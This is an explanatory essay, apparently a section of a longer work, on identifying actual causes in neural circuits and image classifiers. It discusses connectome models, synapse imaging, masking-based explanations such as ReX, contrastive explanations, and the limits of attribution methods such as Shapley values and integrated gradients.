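The researchers used the model to predict which neurons would make a fly extend its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. They then used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies. The movement occurred with 10 of the 11 types that the model had predicted would trigger it, and with four of the 95 that it had predicted would not. In the model, sugar-sensing neurons activated the relevant motor neuron in every simulation with the correct wiring, but in only one of 100 after the researchers shuffled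 the strengths of the connections.

The model was worse at predicting which neurons were necessary. Earlier experiments had shown that five types of neuron were needed for the response to sugar. In the model, only three of these types reduced the motor neuron's firing by more than 20% when silenced. Silencing a single neuron generally had the largest effect when the sugar signal was weak, which Shiu and colleagues attribute to redundancy when the signal is strong. M behaves the same way, because removing one active input silences it on 1110 but not on 1111.

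Some of the failures show what the model was missing. It wrongly predicted that activating a neuron called Phantom would not trigger the movement. Phantom may work by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron, which frees the neurons that one was suppressing. The model can't reproduce this because its neurons are all silent until something excites them, so there is no inhibition to remove. Another neuron, Usnea, seems to depend on peptides, which the model leaves out.

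The fly and worm results are compatible because the tests were different. The fly models mostly had to predict which types of neuron respond, or what they respond to, in pathways that researchers already understood well, whereas the worm simulation had to predict the size of the response for every pair. Shiu and colleagues warn that their model's exact firing rates are unlikely to be right.

The debate was still open in September 2026. Kyllmann and Keesey consider connectomes necessary but not sufficient for understanding how a nervous system works. They describe several cases where the wiring suggested what a fly neuron does before experiments confirmed it. Sar and colleagues still consider the exact relationship between the worm's wiring, activity and behaviour unresolved.

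A model that predicts activity well may still be wrong about causes. The trained models of the fly's visual system had different values for the unknown numbers but performed the task about equally well. Two of these models could predict the same response to a picture but different effects from removing a synapse.

### Watching signals arrive

To explain one spike, we also need a record of the inputs that arrived before it. Such a record is difficult to make, as Aggarwal, Negrean and colleagues (2025) explain in *Glutamate indicators with increased sensitivity and tailored deactivation rates*. A spike arriving at a synapse typically releases either one packet of transmitter or none. A packet contains a few thousand molecules of glutamate, the transmitter used by most excitatory synapses, and they disappear from the synapse in less than a millisecond.

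Aggarwal and colleagues' sensor, iGluSnFR4, is a protein on the surface of the receiving neuron. When glutamate binds to one part of it, the protein changes shape and another part glows more brightly under a laser. With the previous version, iGluSnFR3, researchers often could not record more than a few dozen synapses at once in a living brain. The team screened thousands of variants in cultured neurons, tested seven in the visual cortex of mice and chose two.

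The sensors iGluSnFR4f and iGluSnFR4s can both detect a single packet of glutamate, and both light up in under 2 milliseconds. The fast version, iGluSnFR4f, can follow rapid signals because its glow fades with a time constant of about 26 milliseconds. The slow version, iGluSnFR4s, has a time constant of about 153 milliseconds, which gives a microscope time to image more synapses before the signal is lost.

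Neither version shows everything that Dueweke's claim requires. Both detect glutamate, so they miss the inhibitory synapses that use other transmitters. A flash also doesn't show which neuron sent the signal or what effect it had on the receiving neuron.

The microscope is the other limit, because an ordinary two-photon microscope measures one point at a time, and most of those points lie between synapses. Allen Institute for Neural Dynamics' *SLAP2* describes an instrument that instead sweeps a line of laser light across the tissue. An array of tiny mirrors discards most of the light, keeping only the pixels the researchers selected.

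*Measuring neuronal input-output operations in vivo with random access projection microscopy* (Xie, Seyedolmohadesin and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the SLAP2 microscope can record more than 800 synapses 50 to 100 times a second. If all of them belonged to one neuron with 8,000 excitatory synapses, that would be about a tenth of the neuron's excitatory synapses. At this speed, it measures each synapse every 10 to 20 milliseconds, too slow to show reliably whether two inputs arrived within 10 milliseconds of each other. It can also record about 200 times a second, but then it covers only hundreds of synapses.

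Xie and colleagues recorded glutamate on the dendrites of neurons in the visual cortex, and the calcium that rises in the cell body when a neuron fires. The neurons amplified some features of their input, responding disproportionately to the start of a stimulus and to stripes in their preferred orientation. For these features, the inputs were spatially organised, and input and output were more closely linked from trial to trial. This is consistent with dendrites amplifying the input, but unrecorded inputs could also have caused some of the extra response.

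### What happened before a dendritic spike

Gable and colleagues studied the inputs around dendritic spikes in 19 mice. Each mouse heard a tone, waited for a signal and then licked left or right for water. They used iGluSnFR3 to record synapses on the outermost branches of neurons in a region that prepares movements, and a calcium sensor to detect dendritic spikes. They measured 175 times a second.

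The researchers recorded 2,591 synapses across 64 small areas of tissue, about 40 at a time. The synapses in each area often belonged to several neurons, so the researchers saw at most a very small part of any one neuron's input.

Synapses and dendrites are both more active at some moments of the task than at others, so Gable and colleagues subtracted each synapse's average activity at each moment of the task. Around a dendritic spike, the remaining activity rose at least five times as much on the branch with the spike as on branches that probably belonged to other neurons. The rise began hundreds of milliseconds before the spike but peaked about 100 milliseconds after it. When they counted only abrupt increases in input, the peak was still about 30 milliseconds after the estimated start of the spike.

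Input that arrived after the spike can't have caused it. Earlier input may not have caused it either, because the method doesn't show whether a dendritic spike started in the branch or started in the cell body and travelled back into the dendrites. The synapses most active at the start of a dendritic spike were those that tended to be active when many others were. We would expect the same pattern if synapses outside the imaged area had set off the spike.

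Gable and colleagues can rule out a general surge of activity as the whole explanation, because even these synapses became more active mainly on the branch with the spike. But unrecorded synapses on the same branch remain a possible cause, and they write only that certain inputs "may" drive dendritic spikes.

### Separating thalamic from cortical inputs

In *Thalamic activation of the visual cortex at the single-synapse level*, Chen, Kloos and colleagues (2026) combined glutamate imaging with an intervention to find out why many neurons in the visual cortex respond best to lines in one orientation. In the 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel proposed that such a neuron receives signals from cells in the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. None of these cells responds best to one orientation, but the spots they respond to lie along a line.

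TUM's *Proof for theory of visual perception* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers showed mice striped patterns and recorded synapses on neurons in layer 4 of the visual cortex. They also used light to silence parts of the cortex. Synapses that remained active must have received their signals from the thalamus, while those that fell silent had received them from other cortical neurons.

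The thalamic synapses responded to stripes of any orientation, while the cortical ones strongly preferred particular orientations. SyNergy's *Single-synapse mechanisms shape visual perception* (2026) reports that the thalamic synapses produced no calcium signal in the receiving neuron. The team had first tried calcium imaging, which made these synapses look inactive, according to López Lloreda's *‘Unbelievably beautiful’ evidence extends Nobel Prize-winning model of vision* (2026). An input missing from a recording may therefore have been active but undetectable by that method.

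The team also mapped where in the mouse's view each thalamic input responded to light or dark. In all six neurons mapped, these areas together formed an ellipse that matched the neuron's preferred orientation. Kloos told López Lloreda that a bar in that orientation would activate all the thalamic synapses at once, which could make the neuron fire. If so, a group of synapses causes the spike, and no single synapse in it shows the neuron's preference.

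This is strong evidence for Hubel and Wiesel's account of the wiring. The silencing showed where the signals came from, but not which ones were needed for a spike. The same neurons also received cortical inputs that preferred particular orientations. To test whether the thalamic inputs were necessary, the researchers would have had to remove some of them without changing anything else.

### Which inputs were required?

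Researchers can also activate chosen synapses directly. *Dendritic shaft constrictions shape synaptic integration in neurons* describes a method in which a laser releases glutamate at up to 10 or 15 spines close together on a dendrite. Researchers can increase the number of spines to find how many are enough to produce a given response. This tests whether a group can be enough in those conditions, but it doesn't show that the neuron needed that group when it fired naturally.

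Testing whether an input was necessary for a neuron to fire requires removing that input. Silencing the sending neuron is imprecise because its axon may branch to several parts of the brain. *A bistable inhibitory optoGPCR for multiplexed optogenetic control of neural circuits* explains that researchers can instead use light to silence the axon's endings in one place. Earlier tools for this worked only partly and briefly, and could even increase spontaneous transmitter release. Silencing a pathway also affects many synapses at once, so it can't identify which ones were necessary for a spike.

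In a simulation, researchers can remove any input. In *Network-neuron interactions underlying sensory responses of layer 5 pyramidal tract neurons*, Bast, Fruengel and colleagues (2024) developed a way to find which properties of the input, such as its timing and location, lead to spikes in a detailed model of a neuron. They studied the part of the cortex that processes signals from whiskers.

Meulemeester, Bast and colleagues (2026) extend this approach to large sets of models in *An in silico framework for dissecting the mechanistic origins*. Many combinations of properties can produce the same activity, so a result from one model could be an accident of its settings. The team therefore builds varied models from independent measurements, keeps those that reproduce the observed activity without being fitted to it, and then changes or removes parts of each. If a part is necessary in all the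 models, that is a good reason to test it in an animal. However, the models' inputs follow the typical activity of each kind of neuron, so the results explain a kind of response, not one recorded spike.

Dueweke's claim therefore goes too far. Researchers can identify some input patterns that tend to come before firing, but they can't tell from the sensor alone whether the neuron would have stayed silent without them. Kaspar Podgorski, a lead author of the sensor study, is more modest in the same article, calling the invention a way of measuring the information that comes into neurons from different sources.

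### An experiment for one spike

To identify the synapses that caused one spike, researchers would need to record every excitatory and inhibitory synapse on the neuron, and the neuron's state just before it fired. They would then have to return the neuron to that state and replay the inputs with one left out. If the neuron stayed silent, the omitted input was a but-for cause of the spike.

The number of tests depends on how many synapses were active. In the anaesthetised mice that Cornejo and colleagues studied, spines had about 1.5 detectable events per second. At that rate, roughly 120 of 8,000 synapses would be active in any 10 milliseconds. There would be 120 single inputs to leave out, 7,140 pairs and 280,840 groups of three. If the spike was overdetermined, leaving out any single input would not prevent it, so researchers would have to test the larger groups. They would also have to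 test whether activating a silent inhibitory synapse would have prevented the spike.

Nobody can return a living neuron to exactly the same state, so researchers would have to repeat each test and compare how often the neuron fired. Suppose it fires in 90 of 100 trials with the full input, and in 30 of 100 without synapse A. If conditions vary in the same way in both sets, at most 30 of the 90 spikes would have happened without A. At least 20 would have, because the full input failed in only 10 trials, so those conditions can account for at most 10 of the 30 spikes without A. A was therefore necessary for between 60 and 70 of the 90 spikes. For any one of them, the probability that the neuron would have stayed silent without A is between 67% and 78%.

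## Which parts of an image caused a classification or an error?

Researchers can rerun an image classifier on the same picture as often as they like and change any pixels they choose, whereas they can't return a living neuron to an earlier state. But the number of pixels makes an exact search impractical. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 50,176 of them, and the exact search that Strobel and colleagues built never finished in time with 34 variables. Researchers therefore rely on approximate searches, which find pixel sets with weaker guarantees than the sufficient sets and change sets of the earlier sections.

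### Pixels as causes, the label as effect

*Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) treats a classifier as a causal model with two levels. Each pixel is a variable whose value is set outside the model, and the label is one variable that depends on all the pixels. The model has no variables for hidden neurons, so it can't show one part of a picture preempting another inside the network, as A preempted B in the relay circuit.

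The pixels in an image do not affect one another. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) points out that covering a cat's ear doesn't change the pixels that show its eye. A pixel on the ear does tell us a good deal about the pixels nearby, but that correlation exists because there was a cat in front of the camera, and the classifier receives only the picture.

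Halpern distinguishes an explanation from an actual cause. An explanation has to hold across a set of situations that the person asking considers possible, and for a classifier each situation is an image. A group of pixels with certain values explains a label, relative to a set of images, if it meets four conditions:

1. Sufficiency: giving the pixels those values produces the label in every image in the set.
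2. Necessity: in every image in the set that already has those pixel values and that label, at least one of the pixels is part of an actual cause of the label.
3. No smaller part of the group meets the first two conditions.
4. At least one image in the set has both the pixel values and the label.

Few groups of pixels pass such a strict test, so Halpern also defines partial explanations, with two probabilities. The first is the probability that setting the pixels to those values produces the label. The second is the probability that the necessity condition holds, among images with those pixel values and that label.

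If the set of images contains every possible image, and at least one of them gets another label, then any sufficient set of pixels also meets the necessity condition. This is because a sufficient set shares a pixel with every change set, and the change sets are the actual causes here. An explanation relative to all images is therefore just a sufficient set.

Mothilal and colleagues applied Halpern's definition to classifiers in 2021, but Chockler and Halpern found that this version differed from the original in three ways. Mothilal and colleagues always considered every possible image. Their test for an actual cause, apparently by oversight, allowed other variables to be held at values they did not actually have. They also required the explanation to contain a whole actual cause in each image, whereas Halpern requires only that one of the explanation's pixels be part of an actual cause.

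The last change has the largest effect. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if any of three pixels is on. Under Halpern's definition, each pixel that is on explains the output by itself. Under the changed definition, only the three pixels together explain it, because when all three are on, the only actual cause is all three together. Similarly, a cat's ears and nose might be enough for the label "cat", and so might its tail and hind paws, but the changed definition would accept only all of these parts together.

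### Finding a small set by masking

Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, describe a tool called ReX that looks for a small group of pixels that gets the original label when everything else is masked, meaning replaced with a fixed value. It needs no access to the inside of the network. The search goes like this:

1. Cut the picture at random into four rectangles.
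2. Run the classifier on the 14 versions of the picture that show some of the rectangles but not all.
3. Score each rectangle as 1 divided by the size of the smallest combination that includes it, keeps the label and has no rectangle to spare. If the two left-hand rectangles keep the label together but not separately, each scores 1/2.
4. Cut the rectangles in the smallest successful combination into four and test the pieces in the same way. While splitting one left-hand rectangle, keep the other visible. Stop when the pieces are smaller than 10 pixels or all score the same.
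5. Repeat the process from 20 random starting cuts and average the scores of each pixel.
6. Mask the whole picture and restore the pixels in order of their scores until the label returns.

The number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of pixels, and a typical picture takes about 6 seconds, but the result is not guaranteed to be as small as possible. Chockler and colleagues prove that an exact search is intractable. The scores depend on the random cuts, and by default ReX follows up only the smallest successful combination at each stage. It could also overlook a few scattered pixels that matter only together, because it relies on important pixels lying in important regions.

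Researchers can check this kind of approximation on problems small enough to solve exactly. Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025), in *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*, adapted ReX to formulas with on-off inputs and compared its scores with exact degrees of responsibility. For random formulas with ten inputs, the average divergence was 0.072, where 0 is a perfect match. This was lower than for the other tools they tried, but the formulas had far fewer inputs than a 224 × 224 image, which has 50,176 pixels.

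The sets of pixels that ReX finds are small. For two of the three classifiers that Chockler and colleagues tested, the average set covered about 3% to 4% of the picture, and for the third, a vision transformer, it covered 14% to 22%. In pictures where people had outlined the main objects, only 64% of the pixels in an average set for one classifier lay inside the outline. Some of the rest may belong to another object that the classifier was labeling, but some may well be background.

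Each of these sets is sufficient only when everything else is masked. Chockler and colleagues prove that, for a smallest set of this kind, masking its pixels is an actual cause of a blank picture not getting the label. The set is therefore what would make the classifier call a blank picture a "ladybug", which isn't quite the same as what made it call this photograph one.

### Sufficient, necessary and complete sets

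*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) describes a photograph that a classifier labelled "ladybug" when the whole image was visible. A small group of its pixels was enough to produce the same label when the rest were masked. Restoring a few more pixels (the paper gives both 10 and 20 as the number) changed the label to "eft", a young newt.

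A group of pixels that is enough to produce a label on a masked background can therefore stop being enough when more of the image is visible. This also means that sufficient sets and change sets don't always overlap. A group that is enough on a masked background may share no pixels with a group whose masking changes the label.

Kelly and Chockler call a group of pixels sufficient if the classifier gives it the full picture's label when it is shown alone, and necessary if masking it in the full picture changes the label. A complete group is both sufficient and necessary. They can also require a minimum confidence, which is the classifier's score for its label, from 0 to 1. The strictest version is a complete group with the same confidence as the full picture, which usually means adding pixels they call adjustment pixels.

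They computed these sets for three classifiers (ResNet50, MobileNet and Swin_t) on three collections of photographs, including about 4,000 from ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into 1,000 categories. Sufficient sets averaged about 4% of the picture. Complete sets with matching confidence averaged about 53%. A picture of a washbasin needed 82%:

| Visible part of the picture | Label | Confidence |
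|---|---|---|
| All of it | Washbasin | 0.60 |
| Sufficient set | Washbasin | 0.04 |
| Complete set | Washbasin | 0.757 |
| Everything except the complete set | Toilet seat | Not given |
| Complete set and adjustment pixels (82%) | Washbasin | 0.60 |

The sufficient set is only weakly sufficient, because its confidence of 0.04 was the highest only because the other categories scored even less. The 82% shows how much of the picture influenced the score, but the label depended on much less. The complete set already gave a higher confidence than the whole picture, and most of the other pixels that Kelly and Chockler added brought it back down to the whole picture's 0.60, which it must match to four decimal places by default.

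The classifier's output after a complete set is removed can also be informative. Masking an area around the muzzle in a photograph of a colobus monkey changed the classification to "guenon", another kind of monkey. The classifier apparently needed that area to distinguish between kinds of monkey, but not to recognise a monkey.

### One picture, several separate explanations

Chockler, Kelly and Kroening extended the masking search to look for several non-overlapping groups of pixels in the same picture, each sufficient for the label. The search moves a circular spotlight over the picture, checks whether the visible part keeps the label, and trims unneeded pixels. With a ResNet50 classifier, it found more than one group in 92% of 3,923 ImageNet pictures, and most often three. The share fell to 48% when each group had to keep at least 90% of the original confidence.

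Overdetermination is thus normal for image classifiers, and an explanation that reports only one group usually leaves out others. For example, the classifier correctly labelled a picture of a tennis player "racket", and two of the groups included part of the racket. The third group, which was the most revealing, contained only part of the player's shorts, but the classifier gave it the same label with slightly higher confidence than the other two.

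Different classifiers also rely on different pixels. In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) compared 15 classifiers on the same pictures. The average sufficient group of pixels covered 5% to 25% of the picture, depending on the classifier. The average overlap between groups from the best classifiers of the five types was 0.14 to 0.30, on a scale where 1 means identical groups. The pixels that explain one classifier's label are therefore a poor guide to the pixels that explain another's, even when both classifiers are right.

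### Proving that a set is sufficient

Logic-based methods look for sets of pixels that are strictly sufficient, meaning that they guarantee the label whatever values the other pixels take. They use network verification software, which either proves that no setting of the other pixels changes the label or finds one that does. Finding such a set by freeing one pixel at a time would take 50,176 of these checks for a single image, and each check is an NP-complete problem.

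Reasoning about a simpler network can reduce the work. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes how to reduce a network so that any set of input features sufficient for the reduced version is also sufficient for the original. The first set may be larger than necessary, so the method gradually restores detail to the network and shrinks the set until it can prove that no remaining feature can be removed.

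The proofs these methods rely on "do not yet scale to state-of-the-art models", according to *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026). The paper's method greatly reduces the computation for networks that process each input in a separate small network and add up the results, but a classifier that treated every pixel separately could hardly recognise a shape.

Chockler and colleagues also object that strict sufficiency gives unintuitive results for images. But without it, a set of pixels can count as sufficient for a label even when other pixels from the same photograph overturn that label, as happened with the ladybug.

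### Why this label and not the right one?

When a classifier makes a mistake, people usually want to know why it gave the wrong label *rather than* the right one. That question can have a different answer from "why this label?". Suppose a toy classifier detects stripes, a wooden frame and grass, each either visible (1) or not (0), and chooses the label with the highest score:

zebra = 3 × stripes
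deckchair = 2 × stripes + 2 × frame
lawn = grass

In our photograph of a striped deckchair on a lawn, a towel hides the frame.

| Change | Zebra | Deckchair | Lawn | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 | 1 | Zebra |
| Remove the stripes | 0 | 0 | 1 | Lawn |
| Reveal the frame | 3 | 4 | 1 | Deckchair |
| Remove the grass | 3 | 2 | 0 | Zebra |

The stripes and the fact that the frame was hidden were both but-for causes of the label "zebra". But removing the stripes wouldn't have corrected the mistake. Only the hidden frame explains why the label was "zebra" rather than "deckchair". A masking search would return only the stripes, because they are enough to produce the label "zebra" when everything else is masked, and masking a frame that is already hidden changes nothing.

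A real mistake in the study by Kelly and colleagues raises the same problem. ImageNet labels one photograph "grey fox", but the best classifiers all called it a hyena. The sufficient groups for "hyena" clustered around the middle and rear of the animal's body. None included the tail, although people recognise a grey fox partly by the black stripe and black tip on its tail. Kelly and colleagues take this as an example of classifiers relying on different features from people.

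The evidence doesn't quite show that. A tail typical of a fox counts against "hyena", so we would expect a group of pixels sufficient for "hyena" to exclude it, even if the classifiers had learned to recognise it. To find out why they didn't label the photograph "grey fox", we would need to find the smallest change that produces that label. If making the stripe on the tail bolder is enough, the classifiers used the tail, but the stripe was too faint. If no change to the tail makes any difference, they probably ignored it.

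Sufficient groups were larger for wrong labels than for right ones in all 15 classifiers, but after adjusting for differences between them, the gap was only 2.6% of the image's area. This is too small to identify individual mistakes with any confidence.

### Many tiny changes at once

An adversarial image is one that someone has altered, often invisibly, to make a classifier give the wrong label. The cause can be spread over so many pixels, each contributing so little, that listing them is not much use. For example, a classifier for greyscale images of 784 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, might multiply each pixel's brightness by a weight of 0.5 or −0.5 and add up the results. A higher total favours the wrong label. An attacker brightens each pixel that has a positive weight by 0.02 and darkens the rest by 0.02, which is about five of the usual 256 brightness levels.

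Each change moves the total by 0.01 towards the wrong label, and all 784 together move it by 7.84. If the right label's lead was just under 6, any 600 of the changes are enough to overturn it and 599 are not. This is a threshold neuron again, with the changes as its inputs:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Was any single change necessary? | No |
| How many changes are enough for the wrong label? | 600 |
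| How many must we undo to restore the right label? | 185 |
| How many different groups of 600 are there? | More than 10¹⁸⁰ |
| What is each change's degree of responsibility? | 1/185 |

Here the attacker shifted almost every pixel slightly in the direction of its weight. Saying so is a much better explanation than giving any of the groups of 600, because it describes a pattern across the whole picture that nobody could recognise from a map of important pixels.

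The comparison also has to be with the original picture. Masking a region removes both the attacker's changes and the picture's content, so it can't separate their effects. Kelly and Chockler allow masked pixels to take their values from another image. If that image were the unaltered picture, masking would undo only the attacker's changes. ReX's search might still work poorly, because it assumes that important pixels lie in important regions. Chockler and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial images could break this assumption, though they say they haven't encountered this in practice.

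### Explaining "no tumour"

Masking works best when the label names something in the picture. If a classifier labels a brain scan "no tumour", masking may find no region responsible for the label. The classifier would probably give the same label with nearly any region masked, and it might do so even for a completely blank picture, in which case the smallest sufficient group is empty. Chockler and Halpern observe that ranking the pixels doesn't help either, because a tumour could appear anywhere in the brain.

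They argue that Halpern's definition covers the label "no tumour" unchanged. An explanation of that label is a smallest group of pixels whose values make it very likely and some of which would have to differ, perhaps along with other pixels, for the label to be "tumour". A radiologist does roughly the same when pointing to the most suspicious areas and explaining why they are harmless.

Tumours are rare, which causes a problem. If 99% of scans get the label "no tumour", fixing almost any single pixel at its actual value leaves that label about 99% likely. The same pixel may also be one that would have to change for a tumour to appear there. It would therefore count as a very good partial explanation, even though we learn almost nothing from it.

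Chockler and Halpern's remedy is to consider only scans from patients whose doctors already suspect a tumour, and to require probabilities very close to 1. The explanation then has to cover all the likely tumour sites. If we know how small a tumour can be, a grid of spaced-out pixels is enough. For example, a disc 10 pixels across always contains at least one pixel of a square grid whose pixels are 7 apart. Such a grid has only 1,024 pixels in a 224 by 224 image, about 2% of the total.

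But a net like this explains why there is no tumour, not necessarily why the classifier said so, and classifiers sometimes miss tumours. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, show a scan that a classifier labelled "no tumour" although a human expert had marked one. They look for a small change to the scan that would switch the label to "tumour", rather than for what was sufficient for the original label.

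The method finds the most similar scan that the classifier did label "tumour" and uses ReX to extract the pixels responsible for that label. It then places a small rectangle on the first scan and moves the values inside it, step by step, towards those of the extracted pixels. If the label doesn't change, it tries a larger rectangle. The result is an approximate change set that includes the new pixel values, all of which are based on pixels that led the classifier to label another scan "tumour".

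The researchers tried this on 560 brain scans and 277 pictures of skin lesions that classifiers had labelled as healthy. With a limit on how different the altered picture could look, the best version of the method changed the label for 85% of the brain scans and 67% of the skin pictures. Two methods that use image generators to produce a diseased version of the picture generally made larger changes, and sometimes the result looked like a different patient's picture.

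If a small change makes the classifier output "tumour", the classifier was close to that label. The change doesn't by itself show why the classifier missed the tumour, because by default the rectangle goes where the evidence was in the other patient's scan. A doctor can instead place the rectangle over the missed tumour, which would show what would have to be different there for the classifier to output "tumour", such as a brighter centre.

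### What a list of pixels leaves out

Suppose a classifier calls a husky a wolf, and the only group of pixels sufficient for that label lies in the snow around the dog. This doesn't show that the snow itself caused the mistake, because the classifier received only colours at certain positions. It may have responded to the whiteness, the texture, the brightness of the whole scene or the sharp outline of a dark animal against a pale background, all of which the same pixels carry.

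Classifiers can give different labels based on similar parts of an image. In their comparison of 15 classifiers, Kelly and colleagues describe a picture that ImageNet labels "home theater". One classifier gave that label and another gave "television", although the groups of pixels sufficient for each label were similar in size and position. A map of the pixels can't explain this difference because it shows only where the evidence was, not how the classifier used it.

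To test whether the snow mattered, we need a variable for snow that changes thousands of pixels together. We could leave the dog alone and run three experiments that change exactly the same pixels: turn the snow into grass, colour it green but keep its texture, and smooth away its texture but keep it white. If colouring the snow green corrects the label but smoothing it does not, the cause was the colour.

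## Do attribution scores identify causes?

Masking selects a group of pixels, but many popular tools give every pixel an attribution score, a number meant to express how much that pixel contributed to the output. Heat maps laid over photographs usually show these scores. Three common kinds are the gradient, integrated gradients and the Shapley value.

### Three formulas

The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed:

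gradient score of feature i = ∂f/∂xᵢ

Here f is the output, such as a classifier's score for "zebra", and xᵢ is the feature's value. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the score by 0.02, the gradient is 2.

The gradient measures only the effect of small changes, so it can miss a feature that made a large difference. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network whose output equals x until x reaches 1 and then stays at 1. When x is 2, the gradient is zero, even though changing x to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0. For a neuron that is either on or off, the gradient is zero everywhere except at the threshold.

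Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients to solve this problem. The user picks a baseline b, which is the input that stands for the features being absent, often a black image. The computer then averages the gradient along the straight line from b to the actual input x:

integrated gradients score of feature i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the line

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. The gradient averages 1/2, so the score is 2 × 1/2 = 1. The scores of all features add up to f(x) − f(b), a property called completeness. The method needs about 20 to 300 gradient calculations per input.

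The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the members. We start from the baseline, switch the features to their actual values one at a time, and note how much the output changes at each switch. We then repeat this for every possible order:

Shapley value of feature i = average, over all orders, of (output after switching i − output before)

With n features there are n! orders, so tools such as the widely used SHAP usually estimate the average from a sample.

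### The same scores from different mechanisms

For the OR, AND and agreement neurons with both inputs on and a baseline of both off, there are only two orders to average:

| Neuron | A first, then B | B first, then A | Shapley values of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | A adds 1, B adds 0 | B adds 1, A adds 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| AND | A adds 0, B adds 1 | B adds 0, A adds 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Agreement | A takes away 1, B adds 1 | B takes away 1, A adds 1 | 0 and 0 |

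The scores don't distinguish the OR neuron, where neither input was necessary, from the AND neuron, where both were. The agreement neuron would have stopped firing if either input had been off, yet both inputs score zero.

A different formula wouldn't help if its scores still added up to the change in output and interchangeable inputs still got equal scores, two properties that most people want. The output of the OR and AND neurons changes by 1 between the baseline and the actual input, so each input must get 1/2. The agreement neuron fires at both, so each input must get 0. Integrated gradients has both properties, so it gives the same scores as the Shapley value for any smooth version of these neurons that treats A and B alike.

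### Absent compared with what?

These scores also depend on the baseline. The next table keeps both inputs on and changes only what we compare them with:

| Baseline | OR | AND | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both off | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 0 |
| A off, B on | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Each on half the time, at random | 1/8, 1/8 | 3/8, 3/8 | 1/4, 1/4 |

In the second row, B has the same value in the baseline as in the actual input, so it can't get credit. In the last row, we average the output over the random values of the absent inputs. The AND neuron then fires a quarter of the time when both inputs are random, half the time when one is held on, and always when both are. Whichever input is held on first adds 1/4 and the other adds 1/2, so each input averages 3/8 over the two orders.

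The scores in the last row do differ between the three neurons, but mostly because some neurons fire more rarely than others. The measure in bits that Albantakis and colleagues use also depends mostly on how rarely a neuron fires. The OR neuron's inputs score low because the neuron would probably have fired anyway.

A black baseline has a similar effect on images, because black pixels equal their baseline value and so always score zero. When the toy dot detector fires on 001 and the baseline is 000, C gets the whole score of 1 and its dark neighbours get zero, although they were part of the cause.

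*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the main ways to represent an absent feature. The feature can be replaced with a single fixed value, a value drawn at random from the data regardless of the other features (the marginal approach), or a value drawn to fit the features present (the conditional approach). The paper concludes that every attribution method relies on assumptions.

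### Inputs the network never met

A picture with half its pixels black is unlike anything in most training sets, so the network's response to it may be arbitrary. Sundararajan and colleagues note that this could be a problem for Shapley values, which require many mixtures of the input and the baseline. The marginal approach has the same weakness because, as *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes, it frequently produces combinations of values that could never occur in reality.

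Suppose that two features, A and B, were always equal in training, and that the network learned to fire on 11 and stay silent on 00. It might have learned to copy A, to copy B, or to compute AND or OR. All four networks are correct on the training data and differ only on 10 and 01, which were not in it. But with a baseline of 00, the Shapley values for the input 11 depend entirely on the network's outputs for 10 and 01. The values for A and B are 1 and 0 if the network copies A, 0 and 1 if it copies B, and 1/2 each if it computes AND or OR.

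The conditional approach avoids impossible inputs, but it can give credit to an input that has no influence on the output. If 00 and 11 are equally common, it gives A and B a score of 1/4 each in all four networks, so B gets half the credit even in the network that copies A. Someone who wants to know what this network did with its inputs can learn it from the impossible inputs, just as we had to hold the relay R in an unnatural state to find that A had preempted B.

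Features can also influence each other outside the network, as income influenced expenses in the loan example. If a network adds two features and the first fully determines the second, standard integrated gradients gives them equal credit, at least if both are measured on the same scale and start from zero. But changing the first feature in the world would also change the second. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) accounts for such links using a causal graph of the features, which the user has to know or assume.

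### No better than random guessing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that two common inferences from attribution scores are unsafe in general: that a positive score means raising the feature would raise the output, and that a score of zero means the feature doesn't matter.

The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. Linear here means that when the network's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. The theorem also requires the baseline to include values some distance from the feature's actual value, and the network to belong to a class of models flexible enough to behave one way near the actual input and quite differently elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough.

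Two single-feature models show why the inference fails. In both, the feature's baseline is 0 and its actual value is 1. The first model's output equals the feature. The second model's output rises from 0 to 2 as the feature goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls steadily, passing through 1 when the feature is 1. Both outputs are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual value, so any complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both models. Yet raising the feature slightly above 1 would increase the first model's output and reduce the second's.

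"Random guessing" has a precise meaning in this theorem. Suppose someone uses the score to decide whether raising a feature would increase or reduce the output. Whichever model they face, they are guaranteed to be right at some rate when the truth is "increase", and at some rate when it is "reduce". Under the theorem, these two guaranteed rates can't add up to more than 100%, which a coin toss already achieves. This doesn't imply that the scores are random or that they mislead in every network. For a linear model, for instance, they are a perfectly good guide.

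Later papers sometimes misdescribe the result. For example, *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) summarises it as a proof that no method can satisfy both completeness and linearity, but SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both.

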